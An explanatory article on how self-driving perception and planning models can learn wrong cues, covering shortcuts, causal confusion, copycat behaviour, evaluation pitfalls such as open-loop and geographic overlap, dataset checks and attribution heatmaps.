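# Whether self-driving perception systems learn the right cues

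## What a driving dataset leaves unsaid: the cue behind each reaction

Developers train self-driving software on recorded driving. Each recording pairs sensor data with what the driver did, and training adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the recorded actions. The model may learn to respond to whatever the driver responded to, such as a child stepping off the kerb, or to something else that tends to appear at the same moment. It can score equally well either way, and the difference shows only when one cue appears on the road without the other. Researchers in computer vision, robotics and causal inference have studied this problem under several names. Much of the difficulty starts with the recordings, which don't identify the cue behind each reaction.

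### One braking event, four explanations

Suppose the driver of a recording car brakes to a stop on a city street. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb beside a marked crossing, and the car in front has its brake lights on. The driver also takes this street to work every day and slows at this corner out of habit, whether or not anyone is there. Any of these cues, or the habit, could explain the stop, alone or in combination.

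Even detailed sensor recordings of a drive show when the driver braked and how hard, but not why. *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes one such set of recordings, a Honda dataset of 104 hours of driving around San Francisco Bay. Three cameras filmed at 30 frames a second, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) swept the scene ten times a second, and the car's internal network supplied throttle, brake pressure, steering angle, yaw rate and speed a hundred times a second.

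Honda's researchers also wanted to record the reason for each reaction, so annotators added it afterwards from the video. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) lists the six causes they could choose from: congestion, a crossing vehicle, a parked vehicle, a pedestrian, a sign and a red light. The list does not include habit. In a check on ten sessions, an outside annotator and an in-house expert agreed on 98% of the behaviour labels, which suggests the labelling was consistent. But both watched the same footage, so a driver who braked from habit with a pedestrian in view would have misled them equally.

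Labels of this kind are scarce because they are slow to make. In *CASCADE*, Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,066 clips from a corpus of about 300,000, and each 20-second clip took half an hour to two hours of expert work. In 335 cases the annotators marked a cause as unknown because they could not infer it from the video, and 98 of those cases concerned the recording car's own actions. In 28% of the clips the causes form a chain of two or more steps. For example, the car stops because a van stops, and the van stops for a sign. This complicates the braking event above, since the car in front may itself have been braking for the pedestrian. The researchers call their links expert attributions because nobody changed the scene to see whether the driver would have acted differently.

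A *cue* is any feature of the input that a model's output depends on, such as a shadow, a brake light or the car's own speed. The *reaction feature* is the cue that a driver or a model actually reacted to in a given scene, and it is unknown when the dataset does not record it. "Reaction feature" is not a standard term. Existing terms mostly describe failures (shortcuts, spurious correlations, causal confusion), and the literature has no settled name for this cue.

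### Where a wrong cue becomes visible

A classical driving system is a chain of separate modules. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), perception detects objects, finds the drivable area and estimates how other road users are moving, and prediction then forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. The *perception model* is the learned part that turns sensor data into objects, distances, lanes and signals. The *planner* chooses the car's path and speed. An *end-to-end model* is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a driving plan, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes industry as increasingly adopting this design.

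How easily an engineer can catch a wrong cue depends on the system's design. If a modular system's perception model mistakes a shadow for a person, its list of objects includes a pedestrian that isn't in the labels. An end-to-end model mainly outputs a path. Stopping at the crossing is correct whether the model reacted to the pedestrian, the paint or the brake lights, so engineers may not notice a wrong cue until the car does something wrong.

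Many end-to-end models detect objects before planning a path, but a box around a pedestrian is weak evidence that the plan depends on the pedestrian. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SparseDrive, one such model, by deleting detected road users one at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. On average, deleting a road user that could physically affect the car moved the path 9.5 times as much as deleting one that could not. In individual frames, though, deleting the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as deleting a relevant one.

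Modular systems have risks too. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that a system with hand-specified intermediate steps can respond only to the causes its designers thought to include, and that later modules cannot recover an object that perception missed.

### Wrong cue, missing ability, missing information

If a trained model is driving the car and fails to brake for a pedestrian on the crossing, the failure could have at least three quite different causes.

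- **Wrong cue.** The model learned to brake for the brake lights of the car in front, and today there is no car in front.
- **Missing ability.** The model never learned to recognise this sort of pedestrian, say a person in a wheelchair, although the camera image shows one plainly.
- **Missing sensor information.** A parked van hid the pedestrian, or low sun washed out the image, and no model could have found the person in that data.

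A model may fail to brake for a pedestrian because the sensor data lacks the necessary information, because the model learned the wrong cue, or because it lacks the ability. Each problem needs a different repair, so it helps to tell them apart early. If people looking at the raw sensor data can't find the pedestrian either, the information was probably missing. If the model brakes for the same pedestrian once a braking car is added in front, it may be relying on the wrong cue. If it never brakes for such a pedestrian in any setting, it probably lacks the ability. A single dramatic failure rarely shows which explanation is correct, which is one reason the painted-wall test, where a car drives at a wall painted to look like open road, is hard to interpret.

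A model can also learn the wrong cue when its data lacks the information people acted on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used knowledge that wasn't in the photograph, which would have made the ink the best predictor available. A camera-only driving model has the same problem when a driver pulls over on hearing a siren, because its data doesn't include the sound.

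### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when circumstances change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position rather than shape.

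At least three rules fit those training pictures: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules by the tests they pass. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts pass on those new examples but fail on data that differ systematically. The intended rule passes on both. The usual machine-learning test scores a model on a random share of the data held back from training, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

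*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which arises when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing more often against water. Others come from how people collected the data. Brake lights and pedestrians at crossings would appear together in almost any city, whereas one driver's habit at one corner matters only if that driver supplied much of the data. Recording more drivers should dilute the habit, but it would do little to weaken the correlation between brake lights and pedestrians.

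Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. Brake lights on the car ahead are a good reason to slow down for that car. They are a shortcut only when the model should be reacting to a pedestrian and uses the brake lights instead.

### Causal confusion, and how more information can hurt

*Causal confusion* is a shortcut in which a model trained by imitation links an action to something that accompanied the action but did not cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine introduced the term in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) and illustrated it with two imaginary driving models. Model A sees the windshield and the dashboard, while model B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so in the recordings it predicts braking almost perfectly, and model A learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light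 stays off until someone brakes, so model A does not brake. Model B cannot see the light, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

The same pattern appears in experiments. De Haan and colleagues added a symbol to the screen of the video game Pong showing the player's previous action. An imitation model given the symbol predicted players' actions in held-out recordings better than one without it, but played worse. Their paper also reproduces earlier results from a driving simulation built on a commercial video game, where one model received the car's recent path as an extra input.

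| | With path history | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision figures vary widely, so that row alone is weak evidence. Even so, the model that did better on recordings covered only about half the distance. Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in a model they tested in another simulator. A car waiting at a red light stays still in nearly every recorded frame, so their model linked low speed with not accelerating, stopped too often, and had trouble setting off again.

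De Haan and colleagues express the underlying mistake in the notation of causal inference. Imitation fits P(A | X), the probability of action A given that X was observed, but the car needs P(A | do(X)), the probability that the expert would take action A if somebody set X by hand. If somebody switched on the dashboard light by hand, the expert would drive as before, so the light does not cause the expert's actions.

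Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute this diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, arguing that the trouble is feedback. A car's previous action nearly always predicts its next one. A model that relies on this pattern and brakes once by mistake then receives "braking" as an input, and keeps braking. They note that de Haan's experiments hid nothing from the learner, so plain imitation would recover the expert's behaviour given a flexible enough model and unlimited data covering every situation. They therefore blame limited data and limited models.

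The objection is strong against those experiments but weaker against real driving logs. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved common cause would do harm even with unlimited data, and a siren that no microphone recorded could be such a cause. The dispute matters less than it may seem to someone examining a finished model, because both sides expect the model to rely on traces of its own past actions and disagree mainly about how to fix this.

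### Equal scores, different cues

The work of D'Amour and colleagues gives little reason to think that a high test score narrows down which cue a model uses. A training procedure is *underspecified* when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

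Using the wrong cue, the ink on the skin lesions, improved the score, but here a model with the right cue would score just as well, and nothing in the training data favours the right cue. Codevilla and colleagues saw the same instability in simulated driving, where results varied considerably with the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A finding about one model's cues may therefore not hold for a retrained version and needs to be checked again, even if the data have not changed.

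### Tests that can tell the difference

The available data may fit several cues equally well, so evidence of which one a system uses has to come from scenes where the cues would lead to different reactions. An *out-of-distribution scene* is of a kind that is absent or very rare in the training data, such as a pedestrian on a crossing with no other traffic, if the recordings all come from busy streets. An *adversarial scene* is one that somebody designed to make the model err. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial attacks as the worst case of out-of-distribution data for a particular model. Failure in either kind of scene is a reason to suspect a shortcut, although a missing ability can cause the same failure.

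How the test is run matters as much as the scene. An *open-loop test* compares the model's predictions with a recorded drive, which the model can't affect. A *closed-loop test* lets the model's actions change what happens next, in a simulator or on a track. Model A with its dashboard light would do very well in an open-loop test, because the recorded light is on whenever the recorded driver is braking, but it would run into the first obstacle in a closed-loop test.

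Errors can also compound when a mistake affects later steps. Spencer and colleagues cite a standard bound for an imitator that errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's recordings. Its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε, compared with Tε when mistakes do not affect later steps. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, compounding can raise the number of wrong steps from about one to, at worst, all 100.

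*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes causal confusion as hard to detect with open-loop evaluation, and reports that adding training data kept improving open-loop scores after closed-loop gains had levelled off. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant road users that SparseDrive had been responding to, its open-loop measures changed by less than 0.1 metres. Some models can do well open-loop by relying largely on *ego status*, the car's own speed, acceleration and steering given as input. A closed-loop test is better at exposing such a model, but a crash in simulation doesn't show which cue caused it.

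Finding that cue takes several kinds of check. It makes sense to begin with the dataset and the test scores, which show what cues were available and how well a model could do using the wrong ones. The model's internals come next. *Attribution* methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an output, often as a heatmap, and so suggest which cues to test. An *intervention test* then changes one element of a scene, holds the rest fixed and measures the change in output, like switching on the dashboard light by hand. Painted roads and other unusual scenes extend the search beyond what the recordings cover. Repair and the decision to release come last because both depend on knowing which of the three failures has occurred.

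## Checking the dataset and the test scores for shortcuts

A test set held back from the training collection contains the same shortcuts as the training data, because both come from the same cars, streets and drivers. A few checks on the data and the scores can reveal some of these shortcuts before anyone examines the model itself. The checks cost little compared with a simulator campaign or a day on a test track, and most need only the dataset and some extra training runs.

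### Ten approaches in ten thousand

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 recordings of cars approaching roadworks, and the driver slows down in every one. In 9,990 of them, a warning sign and a row of cones are both in view. In the other ten, the crew has put out the sign but not yet the cones. The developer wants the car to slow down for the sign. A model that reacts only to cones fails on just those ten recordings, an error rate of 0.1%.

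Suppose the developer tests this model on 1,000 new approaches from the same roads. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a sign without cones, so the chance that none of them does, and the cones-only model gets a perfect score, is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. (If the developer holds back 1,000 of the original 10,000 instead, the chance is about 35%.) If one approach does show a sign without cones, the model scores 99.9%, and a single miss gives engineers little reason to investigate. D'Amour and colleagues found a spread of about 0.1 percentage points between copies of a classifier that differed only in their random seed, so a gap of this size could easily be noise.

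A test set would need about 3,000 random approaches to have a 95% chance of including even one sign without cones. Deliberately collecting or staging approaches to signs without cones is far more efficient. Fifty would be enough to tell the two models apart, because the cones-only model would fail all of them.

Few teams train on everything they record, and curation can make matters worse. Codevilla and colleagues collected more than 400 hours of simulated driving and kept 100 hours after simple rules removed simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases. That is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but it could also remove useful rare scenes, such as a roadworks sign with no roadworks behind it.

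A subtler example is the filter in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024). It kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 metres per second or the direction of the path by more than half a degree, plus a random 14% of the rest. It discarded 49% of the data, and the trained model scored slightly better on the official test routes (5.6 against 5.2). The scores showed no harm from the filter, but it could still remove useful examples. If a car passes a stack of cones outside a depot without changing speed or direction, the filter would discard about six in seven of those frames, which show that cones alone are no reason to slow down.

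### Counting how often the cues come apart

The simplest check is to identify the cue the model should use and another it could use instead, then count how often each occurs without the other. The counts for the roadworks are below.

| | Cones in view | No cones |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning sign in view** | 9,990 | 10 |
| **No warning sign** | 0 | ordinary road |

The dataset has no images of cones without a sign, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore a stack of cones outside a depot. A test set from the same source can't show whether the model would ignore them.

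Counting separate occasions is better than counting frames. A single sign-only approach, filmed for ten seconds at ten frames a second, yields 100 frames, but they all show one place on one afternoon.

Most datasets don't label cones, so a team would probably run a detector over the recordings to find them. If the detector misses the cones in 1% of approaches, it adds about 100 false sign-only cases to the ten real ones, so a person has to check the candidates.

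Balancing a dataset by the driver's actions instead of the cues behind them can give important frames too little weight. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained the TransFuser++ model to choose among eight target speeds, and the standard recipe gave common speeds less weight in training. Standing still was the most common, so it received the lowest weight, 0.29, while the rarest speed received 4.76. But the standing-still frames included both long waits at red lights, which are mostly redundant, and stops for pedestrians and stop signs, which are among the most important frames in the dataset. When the researchers removed the weights, the model's *driving score* (the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions) rose from 82 to 85.

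A model can also rely on features that no engineer would consider a reason to brake. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their model reacted better to other vehicles whose make and colour were more common in the training data. Counting the vehicles in that data by type and colour would have shown which were scarce.

### Training a planner without the camera

Some rival cues are present too often for counting frames to be useful. For example, the car's own motion accompanies nearly every action in a driving log, so few frames lack it. A team can instead train a second model on only the rival cue and see how well it scores.

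In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Planners tested on nuScenes predict the car's path over the next three seconds, and the main score is the average distance between that path and the one the human drove. The researchers built AD-MLP, a small planning network with no camera or lidar input. It received only 21 numbers, which encoded the car's recent positions, velocity, acceleration and a command to go left, right or straight.

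AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two prominent camera-based planners. With past positions alone, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29.

VAD had fewer collisions than AD-MLP, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. The scoring grid was also so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' paths counted as collisions. The researchers describe AD-MLP as a toy that could not drive a real car, and offer it as evidence about the test.

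One objection is that AD-MLP had an unfair advantage, because it used a human driver's past positions and the competing planners did not. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) removed the past positions in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and called the result Ego-MLP. They also retested UniAD and VAD with and without ego status. The last column of the table below shows a measure they introduced, the rate at which planned paths hit the kerb.

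| Planner on nuScenes | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Kerb hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD with ego status, blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |

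The objection turns out not to matter much. Ego-MLP still matched the camera-based planners on path error, and they came close to it only when they were also given ego status. Even continuing straight at the current speed gave a smaller path error than UniAD or VAD using only cameras. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, 73.9% of which is straight driving.

Ego-MLP shows that a planner can do well on this test without seeing the road, but whether VAD ignores its cameras has to be tested on VAD itself. Li and colleagues did this by feeding VAD blank images. Its object-detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, while its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the real images but halved the speed VAD received, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD was evidently planning mostly from the car's own speed, though the cameras contributed something, since blank images also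 raised the rates of collisions and kerb hits by about half or more.

The choice of score can also hide the value of perception. When Li and colleagues added a map-reading task to their own simple planner, its average path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, and its overall collision rate rose too. On turns, however, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only about 13% of the evaluation data, so the average mostly reflected straight driving, where the map didn't help. It makes sense to report separate scores for situations where the intended cue should matter.

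Benchmarks newer than nuScenes have closed this loophole. NAVSIM, released in 2024, leaves out scenes that a constant-speed planner could handle and scores a four-second simulated drive on collisions, staying on the road, and progress. Bench2Drive runs the model in closed loop through 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, and AD-MLP completes none of them without an infraction. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes another closed-loop benchmark, on which AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving. The paper argues that open-loop tests remain useful if the scenes are varied enough, but still treats closed-loop testing as essential.

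A test that an ego-status planner fails may still allow other shortcuts. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took a camera-based planner called DrivoR and replaced its view of each test scene with up to ten stored views from earlier drives within 20 metres. The stored views show the road layout and perhaps how busy the place tends to be, but not the current traffic or signals. The table gives each benchmark's own main score, so scores are comparable only within a row.

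| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories, no cameras | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM-nuScenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, a planner that cannot see cars or traffic lights scores nearly as well as one that can. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes where it stopped correctly at a crossing or a red light. In most of them, the human driver had already begun to brake when the test started, so the car's initial motion indicated that it should stop. The planner got the location of the crossing from memory and only had to keep braking for four seconds. It also drove more cautiously in places where traffic is usually dense, so it lost some progress but avoided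 collisions.

Bench2Drive is harder to pass this way because each route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer. Longer episodes alone don't guarantee a large gap, since episodes on HUGSIM-nuScenes last up to 56 seconds and the gap there is small, probably because its scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. The gap widens when other road users force the car to respond.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust v2, the newer version of NAVSIM. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, prefer it to v1, which they consider largely saturated, with the best methods scoring above 90, and unable to reveal a planner that relies on background such as sky and buildings. V2 adds a second stage with computer-generated views from shifted positions, which tests recovery from unfamiliar positions. But the memory-driven planner came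 within two points of the camera-based one on v2 as well, so a high v2 score is weak evidence that a planner reacts to traffic.

### Splitting by place

A model can also recognise locations from its training data. It may then predict a junction's layout from a shopfront or a distinctive sign instead of the lane markings, and a random test set full of the same junctions won't reveal this.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how close validation and test samples were to training samples in datasets used for *online mapping*, the task of drawing the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors. In nuScenes, 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%. Both datasets keep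 each drive within one set, which is enough for judging object detection because the cars and pedestrians differ from one drive to the next. But separate drives can cover the same roads, so a mapping model can still be tested on roads it saw in training.

The researchers then divided both datasets by location, keeping the mix of weather, time of day and type of neighbourhood similar across the sets, and retrained the models. The accuracy score of MapTRv2, the best camera-only model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When the researchers held out whole cities, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

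Two further findings suggest that this drop reflects memorisation rather than harder test areas. MapTR, an earlier model trained on the original split, correctly drew a side road that was not visible to any camera and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. It used images from a single moment, so it could not have picked up either feature earlier in the drive. The researchers also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the geographic one, so the extra frames mostly helped it remember those streets rather than map new ones.

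The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, but some design conclusions no longer held. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had looked clearly worthwhile on the original nuScenes split, yet it brought no significant gain on the new one.

Mapping researchers have adopted geographically separate splits. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the split of Lilja and colleagues as its default, noting that another popular split still has 2.1% overlap. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes, a dataset whose training, validation and test areas for mapping do not overlap. Its designers also checked that speeds, bends and stops were similarly distributed across the three sets, so that a change of place would not also change the kind of driving. However, the validation set for the dataset's end-to-end driving benchmark includes some scenes from overlapping locations.

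It is less clear whether geographic overlap between training and test data affects planners' scores. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it only there, its NAVSIM v2 score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. A similar experiment with two Bench2Drive towns left the driving score almost unchanged, at 61.2 against 61.0. They conclude that memorised geography is unlikely to explain DrivoR's scores. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), however, reports that geographic overlap inflates the driving scores of end-to-end models in general. Two of the planners it examined, LTF and DiffusionDrive, use only the current frame, yet they drew roads that no camera could see. When the training and test locations were kept separate, their accuracy on lane centrelines fell to about a third.

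The two findings may be compatible. *Don't Test Where You Trained* also reports that models can drive well with poor maps, so a planner could memorise a street layout without improving its driving score much. The planners and splits also differ. A team can't safely assume that either result applies to its own model and should run the split itself, which requires one extra training run. If the model draws a map, checking it for correct roads behind solid obstacles takes even less work.

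The same method works for other things that recordings share. If one driver always slows at a certain corner, holding out that driver or corner would show whether the model has learned the habit.

### Looking for leaks from past actions

The car's own previous action is another rival cue. In one form of this, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*, their model tended not to set off again after stopping. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without touching the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. Across models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of such failures rose with the amount of data. Most of their best results came from the model trained on only 10 hours. Recording more ordinary driving added waiting at red lights faster than it added variety. Training the network to predict its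 own speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Removing the speedometer reading from the input may not remove the shortcut, because a model that sees two successive images can work out the speed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the general version, the *copycat problem*, in which an imitator learns to repeat the expert's previous action. Its example is a car waiting at a red light that turns green. Suppose the recording has ten actions a second, with 30 seconds of waiting and 10 of driving. A model that always repeats the last action gets 399 of the 400 right. It is wrong only when the light changes, so on the road it would never set off.

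Wen and colleagues expect a model to copy past actions when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can recover past actions from its inputs. Both conditions are easy to check in a driving dataset. Wen and colleagues also propose a test that records the trained model's actions as it drives, then trains a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The test does the same for the expert's actions. If the model's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, the model may be copying its own past actions.

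In tests on six simulated robots, the imitator was always more predictable than the expert. The prediction error for the imitator was about a fortieth of the expert's on the humanoid robot, and about a third on a running robot called Half-Cheetah. Imitators may act more smoothly than experts for harmless reasons, so predictability alone is not conclusive. But the more predictable imitators also tended to perform worse at their tasks, which supports the copycat explanation.

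A quick version, which needs no simulator, is to score the rule "repeat the last action" on the test set, then compare it with the model on only those frames where the driver's action changes. A model that just copies the last action will do well overall but badly on those frames.

Longer tests are designed to break the link between past and future driving. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) added alternative destinations to 3,888 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset. This produced about 9,100 cases in which the same one-second history could lead to a left turn, a right turn, a lane change or driving straight on. In closed-loop driving, an imitation-trained planner called MTR reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes and about 21% of the new set.

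That drop overstates the effect of copying. MTR proposes six possible paths and follows the most probable one regardless of the destination, so it had little chance of finding the new manoeuvres. When the researchers let it follow whichever path ended nearest the goal, it succeeded in 31% of cases. Some of the new manoeuvres are probably also harder than the ones drivers chose, and there is no record of humans driving them for comparison. The benchmark is sound in principle, since a planner can't pass by extending its history, but the results don't isolate how much of the failure is due to copying.

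Both problems persist in larger models. The robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups inertia and copying into one family of problems, each of which has needed its own fix, and calls the family "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### Inspecting the route input and the expert's habits

A driving model needs to be told where to go, but the instruction can reveal part of the path it is supposed to predict. In nuScenes, researchers commonly set the command to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds, and to "straight" otherwise. The command is therefore derived from the path the model has to predict. If the driver swerved more than two metres left to pass a parked van, the command would be "left", even though no navigation system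 would have given that instruction.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found a more consequential case in CARLA. The best models there received *target points*, map positions about 30 metres apart that mark the route. These models recovered surprisingly well from steering errors, although they had not been trained to. The researchers trained two versions of the TransFuser model, one with target points and one with plain commands such as "turn right". On average, the version with target points completed 84% of its routes, while the other completed 56%.

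The target points were always in the centre of the lane, and the expert's path always went through them, so the models had learned to steer towards the next point. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, the planned path bent towards the nearest point and brought the car back. This worked when the point was close, but when the next point was beyond a bend, some models cut the corner into the oncoming lane. In one such case TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate, so the failure was in how the model used what it had perceived. Replacing the part of the network that turned image features into a path reduced the problem and raised route completion to 93%.

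On the newer CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, target points can be up to 200 metres apart, compared with 50 before, so steering straight at them should work less well. For any other model, a team can check how precisely the route input reveals the lane, and retrain with coarser directions to see how much of the score depends on that precision.

The expert driver that produced the recordings also needs checking. In simulation, this is often a program that has the exact position of every object, including those the cameras can't see. Zimmerlin and colleagues used one called PDM-Lite, which slowed down for pedestrians who were about to step out from behind a parked vehicle. That is excellent driving, but the recordings show a car braking when the pedestrian is barely visible. A model trained on them has to link the braking to something else, and the parked vehicle is an obvious candidate.

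The researchers adjusted the expert to brake later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then clearly visible. Models trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians. The expert's own collision rate did not change, so no one could have told from it that the new braking style was much better for training.

The early-braking habit may also explain a failure at night, when a pedestrian became visible only once the headlights reached them. The expert would already have been braking by then, so the model had seen few examples of a car still moving fast that close to a pedestrian, and it did not brake in time. Human drivers cause a milder form of the same problem when they react to a pedestrian they noticed before the recorded clip began. A useful check is whether a person given only the model's inputs can tell why the car braked in a sample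 of braking events.

### Rivals that nobody listed

These checks can only test for shortcuts that somebody already suspects, because someone has to think of cones, speed, location or target points before counting them, removing them or holding them out. If the drivers in the roadworks example were responding to a narrowing of the lane that came with every sign, a table of signs and cones would not show it.

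Past work suggests that such omissions are normal. Scores on the CARLA leaderboard rose from under 20 to over 70 in two years while the leading models were steering toward target points, which were an official input that everyone knew about. NAVSIM's designers considered ego status and filtered their scenes to account for it, but the memory-driven planner still scored well in another way. Löwens and colleagues say that a model could do even better than their planner using static information and its own motion.

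## Asking the model: heatmaps, probes and stated reasons

An engineer with access to the trained model can examine it directly, which may reveal cues nobody had listed. The three common methods are heatmaps, which score parts of the input; probes and sparse autoencoders, which read the network's internal signals; and written reasons, which some driving models produce for each action. Each method measures something slightly different from what the model reacted to, though the results can look like a direct answer.

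### Scoring the parts of an image

Attribution starts from one output of the model, such as a braking score f, and gives each part of the input x a number. Two simple methods underlie many of the others. The *gradient* is the rate at which the score changes when part i of the input changes very slightly:

gradientᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

*Occlusion* covers part i with something neutral, such as a grey square, and records how far the score drops:

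occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i covered)

The two can disagree badly. Suppose a model reduces the crossing scene to two numbers between 0 and 1, where p is how clearly a pedestrian is visible and b is how bright the brake lights ahead are. Its braking score is f = min(1, 0.3p + 0.9b), which weights the brake lights three times as heavily as the pedestrian and is capped at 1. The pedestrian is in plain view (p = 1).

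| | Pedestrian | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright lights (b = 1), gradient** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bright lights (b = 1), occlusion** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Dim lights (b = 0.5), gradient** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Dim lights (b = 0.5), occlusion** | 0.3 | 0.45 |

With bright lights, the sum is 1.2, well over the limit, so a tiny change in either number doesn't change the braking. The gradient heatmap is therefore blank, even though the model is braking as hard as it can. Occlusion is more useful here because it shows that the model depends mainly on the brake lights.

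Occlusion fails when either cue is enough on its own. If both weights were 1, covering only the pedestrian or only the brake lights would leave the braking score at 1, because the other cue would still be visible. Occlusion would therefore assign each cue zero importance, even though covering both would reduce the braking score to zero. This is a realistic problem because pedestrians and brake lights often appear together at crossings. The model may also react to the grey square used to cover a cue, since a grey square is an odd sight on a road.

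More elaborate methods have further problems. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) traces the outputs of two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, back to the camera images and lists several ways the resulting heatmaps can mislead. Lighting and weather affect the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular place to mark them. Some internal features respond to everything except a certain object, and others respond to ego status, which is not in the image. In GTRS, the image network's structure also tended to produce high scores at the centre of the image, which a reader could easily mistake for a response to whatever was there.

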